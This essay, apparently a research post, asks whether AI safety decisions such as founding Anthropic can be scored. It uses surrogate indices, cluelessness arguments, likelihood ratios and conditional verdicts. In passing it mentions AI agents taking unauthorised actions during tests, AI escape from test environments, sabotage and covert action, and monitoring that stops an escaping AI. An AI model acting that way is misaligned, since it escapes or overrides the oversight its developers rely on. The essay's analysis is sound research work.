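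Bernard and colleagues do not report how often the index got the sign right. In eight of the nine trials, larger true effects tended to go with larger estimates. But in some of their examples, the index predicted worse outcomes for treated people than for untreated people, although the treatment had helped. A rough calculation from their figures for the method they studied most closely suggests that the index would give the wrong sign for an average-sized benefit about a quarter of the time. This assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and don't depend on the size of the effect. The estimate is probably too high, because some of the spread in the errors comes from larger effects having larger errors.

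Technology companies have had better results over shorter periods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used two weeks of data from Netflix to predict results at two months. The predictions agreed with the actual results about 95 per cent of the time, and the index never recommended a change that proved clearly harmful. But agreement was fairly easy to reach because about four in five of the changes had no clear effect at two months.

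*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists from 15 online platforms also consider it rare for a change's short-term and long-term effects to have opposite signs. The exceptions tend to involve certain kinds of change, such as changes to the quality of what people see. When Facebook switched off some of its clickbait filters for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. The specialists know which kinds of change have early results they should distrust because they have run some experiments long enough to see the reversal.

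### Trying to build one for AI safety

An index for AI safety decisions would combine the five proxies, from the timeline shift to the growth of alignment research. The first step is to use past data to learn how the proxies predict the final outcome. According to Sigerson and colleagues, learning an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long-run experiments as the index has components. This index would therefore need at least five, but none exist because transformative AI has never arrived.

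The successful examples also had an advantage that AI safety lacks, because their short-term measures were often early versions of the outcome itself, such as first-year employment as a guide to employment over nine years. The nearest equivalent for an AI catastrophe is probably a smaller AI accident. But accidents may also frighten people into being more careful, so more accidents early on do not necessarily mean more danger.

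The second step requires a group that did not receive the treatment. Riverside had 1,040 such people, but we can't observe a world in which nobody founded Anthropic. Someone has to use judgment to estimate what each measure would have been without Anthropic, and those estimates depend on the same alternative histories that made the measures hard to interpret separately.

Suppose we skip both problems and choose the weights by judgement. Two people agree that founding Anthropic brought transformative AI one month closer, added one developer, raised the leading companies' average safety score by 0.17, moved governments one step closer to enforced limits and added 100 alignment researchers. They disagree only about how much each change matters. All the risk figures in this table are invented.

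| Change due to the founding | Effect on risk, first person | Effect on risk, second person |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival one month sooner | +0.2 points | +0.5 points |
| One more developer | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Average safety score up 0.17 | −1.7 | −0.85 |
| Governments one step closer to limits | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 100 more alignment researchers | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| **Total** | **−2.0** | **+2.0** |

The first person concludes that the founding made the world safer and the second that it made the world more dangerous, although they agree on every measurement. They disagree about whether government attention is good, but their verdicts would still be opposite without that row, with totals of −1.5 and +1.5. When some measures improve and others get worse, people can reach opposite verdicts just by disagreeing about how much each one matters.

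Writing out the weights does show what to study next. The second person's other four figures add up to zero, so their verdict depends entirely on how dangerous an extra competitor is. The first person would change their mind only if they put that danger above 2.5 points. They would learn more from studying how companies react to new rivals than from a better count of alignment researchers.

### When the measures affect each other

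Adding up the rows may also count the same harm twice. An extra developer can make the others hurry, which brings transformative AI closer. If the 2 points for the extra developer already include the danger from an earlier arrival, the second person should not add another 0.5 for the earlier date.

With enough past cases, a statistician could estimate how much each measure matters when the others stay the same. Without enough cases, whoever chooses the weights has to decide which effects to attribute to each measure. The same problem arises when one measure affects another, for example if more research makes companies more careful, or if worried officials pay for more research.

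Confounding is a problem for an index too. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) shows that a hidden factor affecting both the short-term measures and the final outcome invalidates the standard method. The difficulty of alignment could be such a factor. If alignment turns out to be easy, researchers will publish more successes and a catastrophe will be less likely, even if the research made little difference. An index learned from such cases would overstate the effect of research.

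### Asking experts for the weights

Nobody can learn the weights from past arrivals, so a funder might ask experts for them instead. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) did something close to this. They interviewed 21 experts and three skilled general forecasters about events that would change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the responses into 75 forecasting questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how much they would learn from the answers to those questions.

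The most informative question, whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths without an effective response, scored 6.34 per cent of the maximum possible. A question about restrictions on computing power, taken from an existing forecasting website, scored 0.13 per cent. The best signs were therefore disasters themselves, so they would come too late to help anyone prevent the harm.

These scores can't serve as weights in an index because they measure how much news would change a forecast, not how much an action would change the risk. For example, a government might restrict computing power because AI had become frightening. News of the restriction could then make a forecaster more worried, even if the restriction itself made people safer.

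Experts could supply the causal weights, but the index would then reflect their disagreements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while a sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. A decision that cut the risk by a tenth would lower it by 2 percentage points on the first group's estimate and by about a hundredth of a point on the second's. The second group might then reject the decision because of fairly minor drawbacks.

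It would help to know whose judgement to trust when setting the weights. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared people's accuracy on 38 short-term questions from a 2022 tournament with their views on long-term dangers, and found almost no relationship. The specialists had been less surprised than the general forecasters by how fast AI improved, which is a modest reason to listen to them about capabilities. It is a weaker reason to trust their weights, because predicting test scores is a different skill from judging whether a new company makes a catastrophe more likely.

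### Borrowing weights from models and other technologies

A model of the race between companies can supply weights for the index and avoid double counting. In Gan's model, a third company adds 22 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, and that figure already includes the effect of a shorter takeoff. A fourth adds only 6 more, so giving each company the same weight would be wrong.

However, weights from a model depend on its assumptions. In Polborn's 2025 model, where all developers share the same unknown danger point, adding a third developer lowers the risk from about 42 to 39 per cent. The two models give the weight opposite signs, and an index that averaged them would hide that difference. Both also leave out some dangers, such as a winner who seizes power.

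Another option is to use data from older technologies. For nuclear weapons, for example, researchers could count the countries that have them, the treaties that limit them and the accidents so far. But no technology has yet caused human extinction, the outcome that matters most, so researchers can't use these data to fit a statistical rule for what makes it more or less likely. They would have to predict a smaller harm, such as accidents, and assume that extinction would have the same causes.

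They would also have to assume that nuclear weapons and AI are comparable, an assumption that failed even between Californian locations that ran the same training programme. Sigerson and colleagues report that an index learned from experiments on notifications can be very misleading when used to judge changes to how a platform ranks content. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) points out that even a perfect prediction in one study does not mean the index will work in others, and suggests measuring its errors across many trials. There are too few comparable technologies to do that for AI.

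A more modest index could predict something that happens often enough to check, such as whether a company's AI will break out of a test environment in the next year. Researchers could fit the weights on data from some companies and models and test them on others. The index would help judge safety practices, although someone would still have to argue that fewer incidents mean a lower risk of catastrophe.

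Companies might also learn to improve their score without becoming safer. A specialist at the workshop behind *Evaluating for the Long Term* gave an example from online platforms. Suppose people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. A platform could raise 7-day activity by sending everyone a notification every seventh day, but that activity would no longer predict who will stay.

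## Whether these decisions can be scored yet

An index for AI safety decisions needs past arrivals of transformative AI to learn from, and there have been none. A sceptic can turn this into an argument against scoring any such decision today:

1. A score has to give the sign of a decision's effect on the final outcome.
2. A proxy shows that sign only if people have checked it against past outcomes, or if a theory they trust links it to the outcome.
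3. There are no past outcomes to check it against.
4. The theories disagree about the sign.
5. So nobody can give a score yet.

The sceptic's conclusion follows from the premises, most of which look reasonable. For example, Gan's model and Polborn's 2025 model give opposite results on whether a third company makes a catastrophe more or less likely. If the sceptic is right, Ngo can't show that alignment researchers made things worse, and Marks can't show that they made things better.

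### Lenman's argument

The philosopher James Lenman published a much broader argument of this kind in 2000, against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. He concluded that consequentialism can't guide us because we have no idea what most of the long-run consequences of our acts will be. *The Cluelessness Objection*, from an online textbook on utilitarianism, gives the example of a doctor who, many centuries ago, saved the life of a pregnant woman whose descendants included Hitler.

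Even trivial acts can have effects like this. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) describes someone who helps an old woman across the road and so delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child is conceived. Everything that child does is partly a result of the decision to help.

We can't assume that these effects cancel out. Suppose an act has 10,000 unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of good. The typical size of their total grows with the square root of the number of effects, so here it is about 100 units, good or bad. If helping the woman is worth one unit, the chance that it made the world better overall is barely above 50 per cent.

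Greaves still thinks it makes sense to help her. Helping might lead to an extra dictator in the 22nd century, but not helping is just as likely to. The unforeseeable effects therefore add nothing to the *expected value* of helping, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and considers it harmless. *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, a reply that shares Lenman's title, also argues that huge invisible stakes don't undermine ordinary judgements of expected value.

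Lenman objects to the rule that two possibilities should get the same probability when we can't tell which is more likely. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf. The rule gives a red book a probability of one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if the options are ten different colours, including red. Greaves accepts that the rule can't hold in general, but thinks some restricted version must be right, because we rely on it whenever we call an unfamiliar coin toss 50–50.

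Starting with a 50 per cent chance that an AI safety decision helped is questionable if the figure comes from treating "helped" and "did not help" as equally likely, because the result depends on how the outcomes are divided. If the options are "helped", "harmed" and "made no real difference", treating them as equally likely gives "helped" only a one-in-three chance.

### When the reasons are not mirror images

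Greaves thinks the harder problem is *complex cluelessness*, where we have some reasons to think one act would have much better long-run effects than another, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them.

Greaves's main example is a charity that hands out bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives, which affects the size of the population. Some people think the world is overpopulated, and others think it would benefit from more people. The two views rest on different arguments, so we can't pair them off like the two stories about the dictator, and no plausible rule sets the odds at 50–50 just because the arguments are inconclusive.

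Most disputes about AI safety decisions are complex cases. Paul Christiano's argument that holding back human feedback would have made later progress more abrupt is not symmetrical with Ngo's argument that the method brought money into AI too early. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* denies that simple and complex cases really differ, and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

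But complex cluelessness is also very common. Greaves points out that governments face it when deciding whether to go to war or raise taxes, and people face it when choosing a job or thinking of giving up caffeine. Most people weigh the reasons as best they can without feeling paralysed. This is some reason to doubt that complex cluelessness rules out judgement altogether, although people who set taxes or change jobs can at least learn from others who have done it before.

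### More than one probability

One response to complex cluelessness is to settle on a probability anyway and act on it. Greaves allows that this may be correct. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) calls it naive, because a single number doesn't show how little we know. The alternative is to use *imprecise probabilities*, keeping every assignment of probabilities that the evidence leaves open.

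Someone with many probabilities needs a new rule for making choices. Mogensen considers the *maximality rule*, under which a person prefers act A to act B only if A has a higher expected value on every assignment p in their set R:

$$A \succ B \quad \text{if and only if} \quad E_p[A] > E_p[B] \ \text{ for every } p \in R$$

If the assignments disagree, the person may choose either act.

Mogensen applies this rule to two charities. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for less. But saving lives also affects population and economic growth, which very slightly changes the risk of human extinction. So much is at stake in extinction that even a tiny change in the risk could outweigh the child's life. People could reasonably think that saving lives raises the risk or that it lowers it,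 so the rule doesn't require someone who cares only about the overall good to prefer the malaria charity.

Mogensen is also sceptical about work on extinction risks such as AI, because we have no good evidence that this work achieves its ultimate aims and no prospect of getting any. Mogensen is still inclined to believe that the usual rankings of good causes are right, but can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating our uncertainty.

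The maximality rule makes it awkward to score decisions one at a time, because a funder with a varied set of grants might deserve a good score even if none of the grants does. Suppose one grant cuts the probability of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points if alignment is easy and raises it by 1 point if alignment is hard, while another raises it by 1 point if alignment is easy and cuts it by 1.5 points if alignment is hard. Someone who thinks the chance that alignment is hard could be anything from 10 to 80 per cent can't say whether either grant is good. But the two grants together cut the probability of catastrophe by half a point whether alignment is easy or hard. This example adapts a pair of bets that Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga.

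*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) takes the argument furthest. We are unaware of many possible consequences of our acts, and we have a history of discovering considerations that reverse our view of whether something is good. DiGiovanni concludes that nobody can justify preferring one act to another on the grounds that its total consequences for everyone in the cosmos are better. Judging whether a decision made an AI catastrophe more likely is a much smaller task, but AI safety has had reversals too. For example, Ngo now thinks that promoting alignment research broadly is indefensible, a view most funders of that work would not have expected.

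Others think a best guess is good enough. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats our probabilities in these cases as fragile, meaning that more thought or evidence could easily change them. According to DiGiovanni, Lewis also argues that our intuitions about which acts are better only need to be slightly more accurate than chance. DiGiovanni replies that we have no direct evidence that they are, and that they may reflect our biases instead of the truth.

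In August 2026 a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that even people with imprecise probabilities can sometimes rule out an option and choose one that is uniquely best on at least one assignment of probabilities. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, thought this was very weak support for choosing an option. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best option on one assignment but terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause.

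Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed replacing the yes-or-no rule with degrees of preference. One version takes the range of expected values for each option and calculates

degree of preference = gap between the midpoints / sum of the half-widths

If one grant would cut the risk by between −1 and 3 points and another by between −1 and 1, the degree of preference for the first is (1 − 0) / (2 + 1), or about 0.33. A value above 1 would mean that the ranges don't overlap. This measure would let us give a weak score where the maximality rule gives none, but Clifton doubts that anyone knows where the ranges begin and end. The three judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, said that the essays had not changed their minds significantly.

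Herlitz (2019) argues in *Cluelessness and rational choice* that people who want to do the most good should accept that this aim only partly determines what they ought to do, rather than become sceptics. This more modest position may be the most useful for AI safety. If it is right, we might be able to score some decisions and not others.

### Evidence that falls short of proof

A proxy can be useful even if nobody has checked it and no trusted theory supports it, because evidence can make something more probable without proving it. The sceptic is therefore too strict in requiring a check or a trusted theory.

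Suppose a funder paid for a training programme and the field of alignment research then grew quickly. We think this growth had a probability of 0.8 if the programme helped and 0.6 if it did harm, since the field has other reasons to grow. If we thought at first that the programme was equally likely to have helped or harmed, the probability that it helped is now

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57

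The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an observation is if the decision was helpful than if it was harmful. Here it is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, which raises the probability that the decision was helpful from 50 to about 57 per cent. The change is small, but a funder choosing between two otherwise equal programmes could reasonably use it.

People can disagree about the ratio. Someone who thinks harmful programmes grow fastest, because they push people into quick and fashionable experiments, might put it at 0.7. Someone who thinks only good teaching keeps people in the field might put it at 1.5. The table also gives the result of five independent observations with the same ratio.

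| Likelihood ratio | Probability that the decision helped, after one observation | After five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41% | 14% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.33 | 57% | 81% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 88% |

If reasonable people can put the ratio anywhere from 0.7 to 1.5, the probability that the programme helped ranges from 41 to 60 per cent, so it is unclear whether it helped or did harm. More proxies of the same kind widen the disagreement. After five, someone who uses the lowest ratio is fairly sure that the programme did harm, and someone who uses the highest is fairly sure that it helped, although both have seen the same evidence.

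Real proxies also aren't independent. A rise in public interest in AI can increase the number of alignment researchers, companies' safety budgets and government attention, so someone who counts these as three independent observations will be too confident.

The starting point matters too. With a ratio of 1.33, a person who began at 30 per cent ends at 36, and one who began at 70 ends at 76. The evidence moved each of them by 6 points, but they still disagree by 40, and in a complex case neither can claim that 50 per cent is a neutral starting point.

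Even an agreed probability that a decision helped isn't always enough to decide whether to repeat it. Suppose a programme has a 57 per cent chance of having cut the risk by 1 point and a 43 per cent chance of having raised it by 2. It probably helped, but on average it added about 0.3 points of risk.

The reply to the sceptic therefore works best where people agree about which way the evidence points. If everyone started at 50 per cent and put the ratio between 1.1 and 2, their answers would range from 52 to 67 per cent. Their confidence would differ, but they would all think a positive sign more likely than not.

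### Where the theories agree

People are most likely to agree about decisions that remove a danger directly and have few side effects. Suppose a researcher finds that a new model will help someone build a biological weapon, and the developer fixes the problem before release. The fix might make the company a little too confident, but most people would think it helped, whatever their view of timelines or the number of companies.

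People who disagree about much else can also agree on whether a larger decision was good or bad. In Gan's model, better safety research leads companies to race harder, but the total risk still falls. A critic who expected twice as much extra racing as Gan does might still think the research was good.

The theories disagree most about decisions that change who is in the AI race or how fast it goes, such as founding Anthropic or launching ChatGPT. These are also the decisions that people most want to score. Fixing one dangerous flaw is much easier to judge, but it probably matters much less to the final outcome.

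### Why waiting won't settle it

Waiting for transformative AI to arrive will not be enough to score these decisions. The sceptic will no longer be able to complain that there are no outcomes, but we will have seen only one, and we still won't know what would have happened if people had decided differently.

Suppose the probability of catastrophe would have been 10 per cent without a certain decision. We think it equally likely that the decision cut this to 8 per cent or raised it to 12. Transformative AI then arrives and there is no catastrophe. The probability that the decision helped is

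0.92 / (0.92 + 0.88) = 0.51

A catastrophe would lower it to 40 per cent:

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.12) = 0.40

We would therefore learn less about this decision from a safe outcome than we learned about the training programme from the growth of the field. A catastrophe would be somewhat more informative, but there might be no survivors to learn from it.

Medical researchers avoid this problem by studying many patients and leaving some untreated. Without the placebo group in the arrhythmia trial, doctors might have thought the deaths among patients on the drugs were normal for people with damaged hearts. Nobody can repeat the arrival of transformative AI with and without Anthropic, so the decision to found the company has no comparison group.

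Judging acts by their consequences is inherently difficult. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, gives a standard statement of objective consequentialism, on which a morally right action is one that has the best consequences. To find out whether an act meets this standard, we have to compare its consequences with those of acts that nobody performed.

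Hindsight can still help by showing how something happened. Mogensen repeats a story that a boy named Johann Kühberger saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, most people would say the rescue had terrible consequences, even though we can't observe a Germany without Hitler. We know a lot about what Hitler did, and it's hard to believe someone else would have done all of it anyway.

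The arrival of transformative AI might leave similar evidence. We may learn how difficult alignment was, which company built the AI first and whether that company's safety measures stopped an AI that tried to escape. If Anthropic's monitoring stopped such an AI, that would be much better evidence about whether founding Anthropic was a good decision than people's survival alone. We would still have to ask whether OpenAI would have built the same AI without Anthropic, and whether it would have had its own monitoring.

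Funders and governments have to make more decisions while they wait for the final outcome. If they refuse to judge earlier decisions at all, they can't learn from them.

### A plan from 2024, judged in 2026

*Have we already lost?*, a series of posts from April 2026, shows how quickly a verdict can change. It begins with a plan that many people in AI safety were following in 2024. They hoped to gain time by getting companies to promise to pause if their models became dangerous. They would then use fairly powerful but controllable AI to speed up research, and turn its work into technical and political solutions. The plan involved investing heavily in Anthropic, tests for dangerous capabilities, and practical methods for controlling AI.

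| Question | View in 2024 | View in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will companies' promises to pause hold? | They might buy time | Promises by single companies probably won't hold |
| Can Anthropic keep up with its rivals? | Many people doubted it | It matches OpenAI with less computing power |
| Will ambitious technical research pay off? | It was a major area of investment | None of it has paid off in a big way |
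| Will simple, practical alignment methods work? | Many people hoped so | They have worked on more capable models than some expected |
| Might European governments resist an American push for superintelligence? | They would probably hesitate | They seem more willing to resist |

Someone scoring the investment in Anthropic in 2024 could have marked it down because the company seemed likely to fall behind. *Have we already lost?* points out that Anthropic's Opus 3 model was only slightly better than GPT-4 and came out a year later. Two years on, the investment looked like a better way to influence frontier AI development. But Anthropic had also hired most of the field's talent, which would be bad if the company were wrong about important questions. These developments don't settle whether the investment was good overall, because a more successful Anthropic also puts more pressure on its rivals.

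Some of the evidence fits both a hopeful and a gloomy reading, so its likelihood ratio is disputed. *Have we already lost?* counts fast progress in AI as bad news because the plan needed time. The next part describes a benefit of the same progress, which is that people now have concrete examples of danger and tend to be more reasonable about those than about abstract arguments.

The series concludes that the field has not already lost, but parts of that assessment soon needed revising. In April, its author described an American administration that opposed AI safety. By the end of September, that administration had delayed several models and signed a safety accord with six companies. The author was also reassured that AI systems had not tried to sabotage the companies that made them and were bad at acting covertly. But that summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions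 during tests.

These changes are a reason to distrust a confident verdict on a decision whose effects may last for decades. They don't make judgement pointless, since people learned real things between 2024 and 2026, and it would be more worrying if their verdicts had stayed the same. A commenter also objected that this had been the plan of one group, based at the research centre Constellation, and that others had deliberately pursued different ones. We should therefore check whose plan it was before scoring it.

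### What can be scored now

We can judge how well people reasoned when they made a decision if we have documents from the time that show whether they considered how it might do harm and what would have changed their minds. Good reasoning doesn't show that a decision did more good than harm, since the doctor who saved Hitler's ancestor would also be judged to have reasoned well. Sceptics who doubt that we can know a decision's overall effect can therefore accept this kind of judgment, and it still helps anyone deciding whom to trust with the next grant.

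Memory is a poor substitute for documents, because a planner who knows that a promise has failed can easily misremember having doubted it all along. *Have we already lost?* reconstructs the 2024 plan two years later, when its author already knew which parts had failed.

Predictions that have resolved are easier to score. A common method takes the probability someone gave an event, subtracts 1 if it happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result, so lower scores are better. Someone who said in 2024 that Anthropic had an 80 per cent chance of keeping its promise to pause unilaterally gets 0.64. Someone who said 30 per cent gets 0.09, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

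Such scores measure how well people understood one step between a decision and the final outcome, not how good the decision was. Campaigning for promises to pause could have been a good idea even though companies later weakened the promises, for example if they led companies to start testing for dangerous capabilities. Short-term accuracy is also a poor guide to whose views on long-term risk to trust, as the 2022 forecasting tournament suggested.

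Finally, we can give *conditional verdicts*, which say what would have to be true for a decision to be good.

| Decision | The decision was good if... | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Developing human feedback for language models | Holding it back would have made later progress much more abrupt | How suddenly models improve when developers apply a new method to them |
| Founding Anthropic | A less careful company would have taken its place | Records of who else was trying to raise money in 2021 |
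| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Later arrival is safer and no reckless rival overtakes | What the company achieved in the six weeks |
| Drawing officials' attention to AI | They see loss of control as a bigger threat than a rival country | Whether they limit their own country's companies |

Conditional verdicts can bring out agreement that a plain "good" or "bad" would hide. Suppose a decision delays transformative AI, which cuts the risk by 2 points if delay helps and adds 1 point if it doesn't. In general, if the possible gain is g and the possible harm is h, the decision is good on average when the probability that the condition holds is above

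h / (g + h)

Here the threshold is 1/3, so someone who thinks delay has a 40 per cent chance of helping and someone who thinks it has a 90 per cent chance should both support the decision. They can stop arguing about that probability and check whether the values of 2 points and 1 point are right.

A verdict that depends on many premises is less likely to be right than it sounds. Amodei's case for Anthropic depends on three. Someone who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, and thinks they are independent, should give the whole case about a 34 per cent chance of being right. The founding could still have been good for some other reason, but that reason would depend on premises of its own.

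People also have to be able to investigate the condition separately. "Good if the benefits outweighed the harms" is true of every decision and leaves nothing to check. A company that delays a training run could instead publish a list of the security and alignment work it plans to finish during the delay. Outsiders could then find out within a few months whether it had done the work, even while they still disagreed about whether delay helps.
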